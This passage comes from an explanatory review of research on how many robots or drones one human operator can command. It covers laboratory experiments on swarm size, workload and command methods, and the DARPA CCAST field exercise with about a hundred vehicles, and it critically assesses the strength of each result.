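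The two methods also show that a command that reaches more robots can give the operator less control. Each beacon command changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, compared with 10 for each selection command. Beacon users gave fewer commands and caused more than twice as many changes of behaviour, but they scored lower. Among beacon users, those whose commands affected more robots tended to do worse (correlation −0.45). A badly placed beacon keeps redirecting every robot that enters its range until the operator removes it.

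People's scores with both methods fell as the swarm grew, while the autonomous swarm's did not. Kolling and colleagues suggested in 2012 that beacons might eventually work better for very large swarms if operators had extensive training. The only evidence from trained people is limited and suggests otherwise. Two experienced operators who had helped design the system scored lower with beacons in six of the seven missions.

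### Planning a sequence of behaviours

Participants in the selection and beacon experiment switched the robots' behaviour during the mission. Li and colleagues tested whether people could plan the switches in advance with software's help. Their 21 participants had to get ten simulated robots past obstacles to a goal by listing behaviours, such as flocking north or gathering, and how long each should last. They then saw the resulting paths and could revise the list, with up to four minutes for each map.

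Eleven of the participants could choose to use a planning aid. With it, they entered only the durations, and the software searched for the sequence of behaviours that best fitted those durations. This should have removed the hardest part of the task, predicting how each behaviour would change the swarm's position before the next one started.

People with the aid did not find significantly shorter paths or finish significantly sooner than those without it. They mostly ignored it, using it for only about a quarter of their sequences. Li and colleagues give several possible reasons. Participants had to choose durations before they knew what the behaviours would be, and each answer took up to eight seconds. If the durations were too short to reach the goal, the software moved the robots as close to the goal as possible, even if that left them behind an obstacle, which made it look to participants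 as if the software had missed something obvious.

People who often used the aid found shorter paths. But they chose to use it, so they may have been better at the task anyway. Li and colleagues think people may prefer to switch behaviours live because they can watch the swarm instead of keeping a whole plan in mind.

### How far displays and training can go

Poor displays and inexperienced operators may have caused several of these problems. Most participants were students with less than an hour's practice, so they probably did worse than professionals would. In the selection and beacon experiment, participants had 25 minutes of training. On the open map, they collected 49% of the information by selecting groups, while experienced operators using the same method collected 72%, about as much as the best autonomous swarms.

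Better displays can also help. In a third session, Walker and colleagues kept the ten-second delays but had the display also show where each robot would be when a new command took effect. People found 18.9 targets with this prediction, compared with 16.7 with the delays alone and 19.9 without any delay, so the prediction removed most of the harm from the delay.

The display predicted the swarm's movement by assuming that each robot would keep its current speed and heading. That works on open ground but would be much less accurate among obstacles, where robots turn, queue and block one another. A more accurate prediction would need a model of the terrain and of how the robots affect each other. That model may be wrong in the same situations that the swarm's own automation cannot handle, which is when the swarm needs a person.

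Training has a similar limit. People learned to choose between two behaviours or to time one change of shape because the rules were the same in every trial. An operator who has learned how one swarm settles may have to learn again after a software update or a change in the number of drones. Kolling and colleagues recommend more research on when people can learn to time their commands well. They also describe an experiment in which operators did best when they let the swarm spread out by itself and also directed selected groups by waypoints. Operators who combine the two have to learn when to leave the swarm alone as well as how to command it.

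A display also cannot show information it never receives. If a drone loses its radio link, the map either omits it or keeps showing it at its last known position.

Even with a perfect display of the whole swarm, the operator would still have to look at individual drones. In the one-hour budget, 144 drones produce 72 exceptions an hour, or one every 50 seconds. For each one, the operator has to turn from the groups to a single drone and back. If catching up on the groups takes only ten seconds each time, that adds 12 minutes of work to an hour that was already full.

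## What happens in the laboratory when the swarm grows?

In the one-hour budget, adding drones to a group adds exceptions but no command time. Researchers can test this kind of prediction by giving people the same task with swarms of different sizes. Most swarm experiments keep the size fixed, and many that vary it stop at about two dozen robots.

Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, studied people who commanded robots one at a time. Workload rose steadily from four robots to eight to twelve, while performance improved up to eight and then got worse. If commanding a swarm as a group removes this limit, workload should not rise and performance should not get worse as the swarm grows.

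### Watching without commanding

The simplest experiment is to put people near more and more robots and give the people no task. Podevijn, O'Grady and colleagues did this in *Investigating the Effect of Increasing Robot Group Sizes on the Human Psychophysiological State* (2016), with 24 people and groups of 1, 3 and 24 real robots. In a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, Podevijn explains that a joystick or other interface might have affected people's reactions and hidden the effect of group size.

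The researchers measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, and gave participants a questionnaire about how they felt. Larger groups produced a stronger response.

The number of robots can therefore affect people who have no task, but that response is not the same as workload. Someone close to 24 moving robots may find them exciting or unnerving, and might react much less to 24 dots on a map. The experiment also tested no group sizes between 3 and 24, so the results cannot show whether the response climbs steadily or levels off.

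Larger swarms may also be harder to monitor because they produce more small movements and interactions, which can raise workload even when the monitoring is fairly simple. Hunt and colleagues cite a 2014 paper for this, *Biologically-Inspired Human-Swarm Interaction Metrics*, by Harriott, Seiffert and colleagues.

### Noticing that a drone has vanished

Hunt and colleagues showed people seven-second clips of a flock of simulated drones in four colours crossing a map. In each clip, one drone vanished between two and four seconds in, and at the end the viewer had to name its colour. Someone who guessed would be right about a quarter of the time. The viewer then rated the workload from 1 to 7.

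Thirty-four people took part in two online studies in 2026. In the first, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and each swarm was either the same size as the one before or differed by two drones. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size could change by up to 16 drones from one clip to the next. Each possible change came up equally often. Each person watched 100 clips in the first study or 75 in the second, plus a warm-up clip.

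This design let the researchers compare clips with the same number of drones that followed clips of different swarm sizes. For example, they could compare clips of 12 drones that followed another clip of 12 with those that followed a clip of 10 or 14. The table shows how each kind of change in swarm size compared with no change.

| Change from the previous clip | Reported workload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
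| 2 or 4 more drones | Same or lower | No clear difference |
| 2 or 4 fewer drones | Mostly the same or higher | No clear difference |
| 8 or 12 more drones | Little or no difference | Lower |
| 8 or 12 fewer drones | Little or no difference | Slightly higher |

Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases ease people into a larger swarm, but that some of the earlier workload persists after small decreases. One participant called a drop in numbers "a bit of a relief" after trying so hard with more drones. The lingering workload was clearest with changes of two drones and began to weaken with changes of four.

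Hart warned that earlier experience can affect ratings, so a simpler explanation may be that people start from their last answer and adjust it too little. That would pull the rating for 12 drones down after a clip of 10 and up after a clip of 14, without affecting accuracy. A jump of 12 drones may be so obvious that people rate the new clip from scratch.

When the number of drones changed slightly, operators' workload ratings shifted but their accuracy stayed about the same. Large changes affected accuracy but not the ratings. People who went from 8 drones to 20 tended to make more mistakes than when they had already been watching 20, but they did not report a higher workload. A system that relied on operators' ratings to detect overload would miss this drop in accuracy.

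Hunt and colleagues think a large change resets the viewer's mental state. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the effects of small changes, partly because they revised their prediction. In their April preprint, they predicted that larger changes would move ratings further from the no-change level, but the opposite happened. In the version published in July, they predict that large changes bring ratings back towards that level. The reset therefore needs a new test with the prediction fixed beforehand.

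The pattern of small changes in workload appeared in both studies. But each study had fewer than 20 people, and the paper reports no significance tests for the patterns it describes in the averages.

Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones in small steps and using larger changes to clear any leftover workload. The accuracy results support the first recommendation. If 12 reserve drones need to join a swarm of 12, sending them in three groups of four might avoid the drop in accuracy that followed a jump of 12. The second recommendation makes sense only for large reductions, since large increases made people less accurate. The seven-second clips were too short to show how long either effect would last in a real mission.

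The task was also much narrower than an operator's job. Participants gave no commands, the clips were too short to show how people cope with monitoring a swarm for a long time, and no swarm had more than 24 drones. Participants had to notice that a red drone was missing, but they did not have to work out why or decide what to do about it. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often report a missing drone automatically. They expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

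### One button for fifteen robots

A group at the University of Konstanz and its partners had people control up to 15 real robots, and time seemed to pass faster with larger swarms (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Human-Swarm Interaction on Subjective Time Perception*). *Does time fly when working with robots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, gives the swarm sizes as 1, 5 and 15 and reports that the feeling of time passing was closely linked to flow, the state of being fully absorbed in a task.

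The follow-up, *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), also looked at difficulty. Eighteen people sat beside a 2.2 by 1.6 metre arena that held 15 small wheeled robots. In each trial, an odd number of robots from 1 to 15 wandered at random while the others stood still. Participants had to keep the moving robots inside a taped boundary.

The participants' only control was a button that made the robots turn on the spot for as long as it was held, up to three seconds. Trials lasted one, three or five minutes, and each participant completed all 24 combinations of trial length and number of robots.

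The button is a simple collective command that takes the same effort to press for fifteen robots as for one. Even so, people found the task harder and felt more emotionally aroused as the number of moving robots rose. Reported difficulty differed significantly in 22 of the 28 pairs of swarm sizes. The other six were pairs of similar sizes, such as 13 and 15.

A likely reason is that participants had more robots to watch and had to press the button more often. Suppose each moving robot heads for the boundary twice a minute. A single robot then needs turning every 30 seconds, but in a group of fifteen, one needs turning every two seconds on average, which is less time than the longest press takes. Each press also turns robots that were not heading for the boundary, and may leave some of them facing it.

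This exposes a weakness in the one-hour budget, which assumed that a group needs a new command every five minutes however many drones it contains. That assumption is reasonable if the drones can divide up a search area and stay in their own parts of it. But if any drone's mistake means the operator must command the whole group, a larger group needs commands more often, and the operator's total effort grows even though each command takes the same effort. Better automation could remove this problem, since a robot that could detect the tape would not need the button.

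The number of moving robots affected some other ratings very differently. People felt that time passed more slowly with one robot than with any larger number, but their ratings did not differ significantly among the larger numbers. The number of robots had no significant effect on how long people thought a trial had lasted or how pleasant they found it. All the measures were people's own ratings, so the results do not show whether more robots escaped when more were moving.

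Participants found five-minute trials harder than shorter ones. Kaduk and colleagues write that swarm size had an especially strong effect on difficulty in the longest trials, but their test for this was not significant (p = 0.15). The evidence therefore supports separate effects of swarm size and trial length.

They suggest that a system could stop some robots when the operator is struggling. This might work, because difficulty depended on how many robots were moving, even though the stationary ones stayed in view throughout. In a drone swarm, it would mean landing some of the aircraft, which would relieve the operator but reduce what the swarm can do.

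### The number of vehicles a mission needs

These experiments are difficult to interpret because changing the size of a swarm changes the mission as well as the operator's work. *Determining Effective Swarm Sizes for Multi-Job Type Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) works out how many vehicles a mission needs. Hunt and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that no single limit applies to every operator, but its model does not limit the operator's attention.

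In the model, a swarm searches an area and finds jobs, such as a fire to put out or a person to rescue. Each job temporarily takes a certain number of vehicles away from the search. If too few vehicles are free when the swarm finds a job, the swarm abandons it permanently. The model uses a form of queueing theory that also describes computer users competing for shared resources.

One example has a grid of 10,000 squares and three types of job, with time measured by the number of squares the swarm crosses. The first type needs 15 vehicles for an average of 2,500 squares, the second needs 5 vehicles for 5,000, and the third needs 10 vehicles for 3,000. The average number of vehicles busy with one type is:

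vehicles busy = (jobs ÷ squares in the grid) × length of job × vehicles per job

With five jobs of each type, this gives 18.75 + 12.5 + 15, or about 46 vehicles, if the swarm never drops a job. With 5, 10 and 15 jobs of the three types, the total rises to about 89. Both swarms would need more vehicles, because jobs arrive unevenly and some vehicles must keep searching.

People find this hard to judge without help. In a companion study, *Swarm Size Planning Tool for Multi-Job Type Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2018), 20 people chose swarm sizes for ten simulated missions. They had to keep their score low while dropping no more than five jobs. Each vehicle added 15 points, each dropped job 20 and each unsearched square 10. Half the participants also saw a graph of how many dropped jobs the model predicted for each swarm size.

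Participants with the graph chose smaller swarms than those without it, left about a seventh as much ground unsearched and halved the total cost. They dropped more jobs, because a dropped job cost little more than a vehicle. Some of their advantage came from choosing sizes such as 57 vehicles instead of 55. Every job needed a multiple of five vehicles, so jobs could occupy an entire swarm of 55 but always left at least two vehicles in a swarm of 57 free to search.

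In a later study with a similar aid, *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions* (Chandarana, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), operators chose swarm sizes more effectively and stayed aware enough during missions to judge how the swarm was doing.

Participants in the 2018 study chose the swarm size and the simulation then ran by itself, so the study did not test how many vehicles would overload a person. Its results do show why a mission score alone is a poor guide to operator capacity. A mission that needs 89 vehicles will probably go better with 100 than with 50, even if the operator finds 100 harder to manage.

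### From 50 robots to 200

In their experiment comparing selected groups with beacons, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis dealt with this problem by making each robot weaker as the swarm grew, to keep the swarm's total capability about the same. A robot in the swarm of 200 collected information at a quarter of the rate of one in the swarm of 50, and its radio range was 25 units instead of 60. Each of the 32 participants commanded swarms of 50, 100, 150 and 200 robots, in an order that varied between people.

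The figures below, from Kolling and colleagues' 2013 analysis, give the average share of the available information that each swarm collected. The last two columns are for the wandering robots and the advanced autonomous swarm, neither of which had an operator.

| Robots | Operator selecting groups | Operator placing beacons | Wandering robots | Advanced autonomous swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.0% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 49.8% |
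| 100 | 35.5% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 50.2% |
| 150 | 28.1% | 25.5% | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| 200 | 31.2% | 27.1% | 32.1% | 50.8% |

With 50 robots, people did at least as well as the wandering robots, though not as well as the advanced swarm. With 150 and 200, they also did slightly worse than the wandering robots, though that gap could be due to chance. Between 50 and 200 robots, straight lines fitted to the raw scores fall by about 18% for people selecting groups and about 32% for people using beacons. Most of the drop came by 150 robots. None of the autonomous swarms' scores changed significantly with size. Kolling and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger swarms were no less capable and that people found them harder to instruct.

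Operators gave no more commands to 200 robots than to 50, because each command reached more robots in the larger swarm. In that sense the work of commanding stayed constant, as the theory of collective command predicts, but the results got worse. Kolling and colleagues suggest that operators lost precision, because a command meant for 40 robots fits each of them less well than a command meant for 10.

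Participants who selected groups of robots did better with large swarms when they gave more commands, but those who used beacons showed no such trend. For group selection, the correlation between the number of commands and the score was 0.11 with 50 robots, 0.47 with 100, 0.37 with 150 and 0.79 with 200 (Kolling and colleagues, 2012). So an operator could keep the effort of commanding constant as the swarm grows, but would probably do worse on the mission. The correlations are rough because each rests on about 16 missions. The busiest participants may also have been the most skilled.

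The weaker robots complicate the comparison. Their shorter radio links left people less room to spread the swarm out without losing contact with part of it. The autonomous swarms coped with this, but it may have hurt the tactics people used. In practice, an operator who went from 50 drones to 200 would normally get drones of the same quality, so the mission might improve even if the operator got less out of each one.

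### Level workload and falling scores

The Kolling papers report scores and commands but not how hard people felt they were working. The most direct support for constant felt effort is a master's thesis by Pendleton (2013), *Human-Swarm Interaction: Effects on Operator Workload, Scale, and Swarm Topology*. Pendleton studied swarms whose operators use a small set of inputs to change the behaviour of many robots at once. Workload stayed stable as the swarm grew but depended on the style of interaction.

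This is compatible with the falling scores in the Kolling experiment. An operator who gives 200 robots the same number of commands as 50 may feel no busier but have less control over each robot. The operator's capacity would then be 200 or more if measured by workload, but lower if measured by performance. Hunt and colleagues also cite work by Morrow and Zawodniok (2024) suggesting that performance may improve with swarm size up to a point and then decline as operators tire.

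The experiments in which people watched or commanded robots compare as follows:

| Task | Robots | What stayed level | What rose or got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, Podevijn and colleagues | 1 to 24 | People had no task | Physical and emotional response |
| Noticing a missing drone, Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 | Accuracy after small changes | Errors after large increases |
| Turning every robot with one button, Kaduk and colleagues | 1 to 15 | The command itself | Difficulty and arousal |
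| Commanding selected groups or placing beacons, Kolling and colleagues | 50 to 200 | Number of commands | Mission scores fell |

The evidence that effort stays constant as the swarm grows therefore covers only giving commands, and it holds only if a larger swarm does not need commands more often. The evidence on watching the swarm suggests that effort increases with its size, but it comes from small groups. There is hardly any direct evidence on diagnosing faults, because the closest task was naming the colour of a missing drone.

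Only the Kolling experiment clearly covers the range from dozens to hundreds. The studies that measured the demand on people watching or steering robots used at most 24, so extending their results to 200 would be a guess. Each added robot may keep making the task harder, or people may at some point stop following individual robots and see the swarm as a single object. That could keep their workload from rising, but they would be less likely to notice a missing drone.

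A laboratory test could settle much of this by giving the same people 25, 50, 100 and 200 drones of equal quality, with enough work for every drone and faults that a person must diagnose. It would need to record workload, commands, missed faults and mission results together. The evidence on workload with about a hundred vehicles comes instead from field missions, where *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) assessed two trained swarm commanders.

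## What happened when one person commanded about a hundred real vehicles?

Unlike the RISE team, the CCAST team measured workload at the Fort Campbell exercise in November 2021, where two commanders took turns running its swarm of drones and ground robots through a mock town. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size. The commanders completed their missions, and 377 of the 12,181 usable workload estimates (about 3%) reached the overload range.

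The software made one estimate every five seconds, so that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours of recording. Adams, Hamell and Walker describe the data as the first of their kind from one person deploying a real swarm in a town. How far the data support their answer depends on how many of the vehicles were real and how the software made its estimates.

### Commanding from inside a headset

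The defence contractor Raytheon BBN led the CCAST team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. Adams works at Oregon State, and Hamell and Walker work at SIFT, so all three authors came from organisations that built the system.

CCAST's commands are called tactics. Besides inspecting a building, vehicles can cordon off an area, explore indoors, follow one another, go to a point or return home. The commander can choose vehicles for a tactic one by one, choose a labelled group, or leave the choice to a central program called the dispatcher, which picks the closest free vehicles with the right equipment.

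Before a mission, the team arranges tactics into a plan and rehearses it in simulation. Some tactics start at once, some start when an earlier one finishes, and others wait for the commander's signal. A typical plan first sends vehicles all over the town to gather information, then uses what they find to locate a target, and finally secures it. The commander can launch dozens of vehicles with one signal. But one of the commanders pointed out that there was no real way to amend the plan during the mission, so the commander had to respond to anything new with a fresh tactic.

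The commander works in virtual reality, using an interface called I3. It shows the town as a three-dimensional model, which the commander can turn, enlarge or drag with a hand controller. Vehicles that share a tactic appear in the same shade. Pointing at a vehicle shows its battery level, radio link, equipment and current task, and whether it is real or simulated. A panel on the commander's left lists the tactics under way, another on the right lists known hazards, and a synthetic voice announces failed tactics. The commander can also hide whole classes of object to reduce clutter. I3 offers both views that the display experiments compared, the group and the individual vehicle.

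Some of the printed tags that DARPA had put up around the town could neutralise a vehicle over Bluetooth, putting it out of action. A neutralised ground robot then drove to a medic, if the swarm had found one, and a neutralised drone flew home. To revive the drones, a person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device, but this was safe only after many of them had landed. The commander had to keep track of which vehicles were neutralised, which were blocked and which had finished.

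The commander never had to judge from a blurred image whether a shape was a person, because software read the tags. I3 showed no live video, because in earlier exercises the pictures had been too poor and the radio links too unreliable. Adams, Hamell and Walker expect that a less certain recognition system, or even a few video feeds, could increase the workload.

### Counting the vehicles

CCAST's swarms grew over the programme. The team had up to 55 drones and 30 ground robots at the third exercise, and up to 50 drones and 60 ground robots at the fourth. The fifth never took place. For the sixth, at Fort Campbell, the team had hoped for at least 250 vehicles but arrived with 139 drones and 44 ground robots, according to Brown and Adams. The whole fleet was therefore 183 vehicles, but in the shifts with workload data, the team never set out more than 140 real vehicles at once.

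The team also added simulated vehicles, which looked and responded like real ones in I3. They are easier to look after because they always carry out their orders and cannot block one another. A real drone may receive a task and never take off, so the paper counts "tasked" and "active" real vehicles separately.

On 16 November, the day with the most detailed results, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, of which between 73 and 91 were real. The team first set out 91 real vehicles, 81 of them drones, and the commander deployed 74 different ones in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles. The paper does not divide the 103 into real and simulated, so the range allows for anywhere up to 30 simulated ones. The vehicles were not all moving at once, because drones kept returning home to have their batteries changed or to wait for the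 medic.

Some published figures are higher. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that one operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system. None of the fourteen shifts in the paper's appendix has that combination. The closest is the last shift, in which two people together commanded 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles.

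### Estimating workload from a heartbeat

The commander wore a chest strap, which recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone. A noise meter sat on the table. Every five seconds, software used thirty-second stretches of these signals to estimate several kinds of workload: cognitive, auditory, speech and physical. It then combined them with a figure for visual workload into one score:

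overall workload = 100 × (measured workload + filled-in workload) ÷ 70.4

The 70.4 figure is the highest raw score in the computer model the researchers used for reference. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload, when a person has too little to do. Both thresholds came from the group's earlier work on the algorithm. The overload threshold is also 60 in IMPRINT Pro, the US Army modelling tool behind the algorithm. Nobody had checked whether either threshold matches the point at which a swarm commander starts to make mistakes.

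The "filled-in" term is the biggest weakness. The headset had no eye tracker and left no room for one, so the researchers took the average visual workload from a model of one person supervising one large drone. The visual part of the score was the same whether the commander was watching five vehicles or ninety. Watching is the work most likely to grow with the swarm, but it could affect the score only indirectly, by changing the commander's heartbeat, breathing or voice. Both commanders thought visual workload mattered. When Adams, Hamell and Walker asked them to divide 100 points among the kinds of workload, one gave 35 points to vision, more than to anything else, and the other gave it 20.

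Speech data were also missing for the first two days and almost all of the last shift. The noise meter kept cutting out. In the five shifts in which it worked at all, only 21.9% of readings were good, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values drawn around the average.

Stress caused errors in the opposite direction, because the software counted some of its effects as physical effort. On 16 November, the physical estimate exceeded 60 at times when the commander was hardly exerting themselves. Some of the overload in the results may therefore reflect stress.

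The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 on the same 100-point scale, well below the software's average estimate of 46.6. A short peak can fall between ratings that far apart, and on 17 November the experimenter was distracted and missed the one rating that would have coincided with a high estimate.

### A launch in front of visitors

About 35 people from the armed services and other agencies came to watch on 16 November. CCAST aimed to launch all the vehicles at once and keep them moving for half an hour. Fifteen minutes before the start, the commander rated their own stress at the maximum.

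At 10:00 the commander launched a plan of eight tactics, each for several vehicles, and many vehicles soon blocked one another. Normally the commander would have waited for them to find their own way out, but with an audience, the commander began issuing extra tactics early to push the swarm out over the town. The first overload estimates came within five minutes.

The highest workload estimate of the day, 70.23, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck above the launch area and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or run into a hazard. Another busy spell began at about 10:19, when the commander issued fourteen tactics in roughly a minute. These sent out larger groups, which caused more blockages, and workload stayed in the overload range continuously for 2 minutes 10 seconds.

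70 of the 432 estimates from this period (16.2%) were of overload. After the visitors left at 10:35, the share fell to 4.7% (57 of 1,216).

The longest overload of the shift began at 10:43, after they had gone, and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, about three-quarters of all the overload in the rest of the shift. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries. The physical estimate was suspiciously high then too, so stress and tiredness may have added to the score.

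The highest peak and the longest overload both came while the commander was trying to find out the swarm's state, the kind of work that Olsen and Goodrich had expected to limit fan-out. Commands also added to the load, mostly while the commander was preparing them. The score tended to rise before the commander issued a tactic, especially one that required choosing particular vehicles. Large launches added much less to the load. At 10:53 the commander loaded the second phase of the plan and launched it within about a minute, and no overload was reported until the commander began preparing more drone launches by hand.

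### Overloaded with almost nothing flying

The longest overload of the exercise came the next day, when the commander had few vehicles to command. The plan was for 118 real vehicles, but the commander had launched only two by 12:40. Gusts reached 28 miles an hour, stronger than any the team had flown in. The radio network also kept failing, and restarting it meant restarting every vehicle and the dispatcher too.

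At 12:45 the team temporarily gave up on real vehicles and restarted with 30 simulated ones. The commander prepared tactics and tried to send them, but the system still did not work properly. Around this time, workload stayed in the overload range for 4 minutes 15 seconds, averaging 65. This episode made up about two-thirds of the shift's overload.

Half an hour later the system was working, and the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks at once. The score rose but generally stayed within the normal range.

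Then the real vehicles launched, and I3 stopped showing where they were. The commander's workload rose again when the positions reappeared, because the team's oldest drones were falling, probably because of the wind, and colleagues were urging the commander to land the rest.

Both commanders described the same kinds of trouble. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the automatic assignment of vehicles. Early on, the dispatcher assigned real and simulated vehicles without distinguishing between them, so the commander had to pick only simulated drones from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The same commander described working with positions half a minute or more out of date as "flying blind".

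The other commander never felt so overloaded that their performance suffered, but also found choosing individual vehicles hard work. One of the two called it tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for anything else. They also mentioned placing waypoints within a couple of feet of a tag, nudging ground robots into exactly the right spot, and answering teammates who kept switching between asking for information and asking for new tactics. One said that launching a mission plan caused a lot of anxiety but little work.

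In other words, the commanders struggled most when collective command broke down and they had to deal with vehicles singly.

### Workload and swarm size, shift by shift

The appendix lists the vehicles the team planned to have available in each shift. Comparing these lists with the workload estimates gives a rough test of whether larger swarms meant more work. The first four shifts used only simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room because of rain.

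| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Average workload | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | First | 0 | 80 | 45.3 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | First | 0 | 26 | 51.9 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | Second | 0 | 26 | 47.7 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 | First | 0 | 17, then 93 | 44.2 | 0% |
| 12 Nov | Second | 55 | 25 | 48.7 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov | First | 74 | 20 | 44.4 | 2.2% |
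| 14 Nov | First | 86 or 93 | Up to 118 | 43.1 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov | Second | 91 | 30 | 50.5 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | Second | 118, then 81 | Up to 125 | 50.3 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | First | 31 | 0 | 41.7 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | Second | 27 | 0 | 48.4 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | First (measured) and second | 140 | 50 | 42.2 | 0% |

Two figures appear for 14 November because the paper gives a total of 93 real vehicles, while its counts of drones and ground robots add up to 86.

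One commander had the highest share of overload while commanding 26 simulated vehicles, one of the smallest swarms. An hour and a half later, the other commander had no overload with the same number of simulated vehicles.

Workload seems to have depended more on who was in command than on the number of vehicles. In the shifts at the mock town, workload averaged 43.0 for the first commander and 49.6 for the second. The second commander's score was only about two points higher with 91 real vehicles than with 27. Overload was more than three times as common with 91, but that was the shift with the visitors.

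This is weak evidence that the number of vehicles made little difference. Nobody varied the size of the swarm while keeping the mission the same. The smallest real swarms flew in the last two days, when the commanders had the most practice and another team's vehicles were operating in half of the town. The table also shows the number of vehicles available, which on 17 November had little to do with the number in the air. Because visual workload was fixed at one value, part of any increase in workload could not have shown up.

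### The largest swarm had two commanders

For the final shift, on the afternoon of 18 November, DARPA wanted the largest swarm yet. CCAST set out 140 real vehicles, and the other team set out 181. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives the combined total as more than 300 platforms. That many did fly, but the teams worked in separate halves of the town, and two people shared CCAST's half.

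The CCAST commanders split their area into east and west, and the second commander ran the mission plan. The researchers recorded workload only for the first commander, whose workload score never reached 60.

Even that record has large gaps. The microphone failed, so the speech estimate came from the reference model, as did the visual estimate. The log of tactics did not show which commander issued each tactic, and it left out those in the mission plan. The count of vehicles with tasks only increased, for an unknown reason. The network failed repeatedly, so the researchers have no vehicle data for parts of the shift. The pair deployed 110 of the 190 real and simulated vehicles.

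The first commander said that sharing the job had lowered the workload. The second said that sharing had raised it, because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. The sensors were on the first commander, so the low score for the largest swarm is weak evidence of what one person can do, or even of what the two did together.

### How far the "yes" goes

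Both commanders were developers who had joined the project in 2017, and each used I3 for three to eight hours a week. An ordinary soldier might need much longer to understand why a drone was blocked or what an unexpected symbol meant. Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, reports that the next step was to test the swarm with a trained soldier in command instead of an engineer.

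The commander also had help from people who laid out the vehicles, ran the dispatcher, watched for danger and changed the batteries. A teammate often told the commander which building to inspect next, so the commander didn't do all the tactical thinking. Even the programme's goal involved two people, which DARPA's programme manager, Timothy Chung, described to Steinquest as "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander".

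The paper reports that the commanders succeeded, but it doesn't score the missions or report how many tags the swarm missed, how long blocked drones waited, or how many faults went unnoticed. Without those figures, the commanders' comfortable workload doesn't show that they ran the swarm well.

In other ways the test was much harder than a laboratory experiment. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. The command room was so cold that the commanders kept the hand controllers inside their clothes to stop them from failing. Shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, and the commanders dealt with wind, lost signals and crashing drones. Both commanders kept going in these conditions, and a study in which students steer dots for five minutes can't show whether a person could do this.

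Adams has answered some of the doubts in an interview, Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*. Adams says that sustained overload wears people down, but that the commanders were overloaded for only a few minutes at a time. When asked afterwards, they said they had never felt unable to continue. That fits with the paper, although one of them had felt "red lined".

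Adams was not surprised that one person could supervise more than a hundred vehicles, because the vehicles can recover from most problems without help. Drones in a swarm that size must rarely need a person. If each of a hundred drones needed help once every ten minutes, the operator would get a request every six seconds on average. Adams calls the results a first step and "not … a final solution".

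The exercise shows that an expert with a support team can direct a mission with about 70 to 90 real vehicles for a couple of hours, with short periods of overload. It does not show the upper limit, because the researchers never added vehicles until performance broke down.

### A later test with delivery drones

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) filled two of the gaps by measuring visual workload with an eye tracker and deliberately varying the number of drones.

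Six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions. In the first, about 30 drones were in the air. In the second, some pilots had about 90 and others had 62, because the simulator produced fewer flights in the second week for unknown reasons. At set times, crewed aircraft came close or the weather turned bad.

Average workload hardly changed and stayed well below the overload threshold. It was 28.5 or 29.4 in the first session, depending on how many launch sites the drones used, and 29.2 in the second. The pilots correctly answered about 93% of questions about the situation with fewer drones and 96% with more.

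Before the test, the researchers had predicted something quite different. Their modelling tool normally adds the same workload for every extra drone. Drawing partly on the Fort Campbell results, they replaced this with a logarithmic rule:

workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here a is the workload of watching one drone and n is the number of drones. The idea is that people scan a crowded screen more efficiently than a sparse one, so each added drone adds less workload than the one before. Going from 30 drones to 90 raises this part of the workload by only about 20%, whereas the old rule would triple it. The full model still predicted overload in both sessions, with average scores of 78 and 92. The measured scores were less than half the predicted ones and did not rise.

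Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Every pilot had the larger number of drones in the second session, after an hour of practice, and the researchers themselves attributed the better answers to learning. Pilots also clicked less and looked up the instructions less often in the second session, as people do once they know a task. Practice could have hidden a moderate increase in workload.

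The job also depended very little on the number of drones. The drones took orders, flew and landed by themselves, and in this test a pilot could only pause new departures. About 72% of the pilots' interactions were with the display of crewed aircraft, and only 17% were with the display of their own drones. Tripling the number of drones added no crewed aircraft, so the main part of the work stayed the same. The delivery drones also had no shared task, and none of them got stuck and needed a person to free it, as happened in CCAST.

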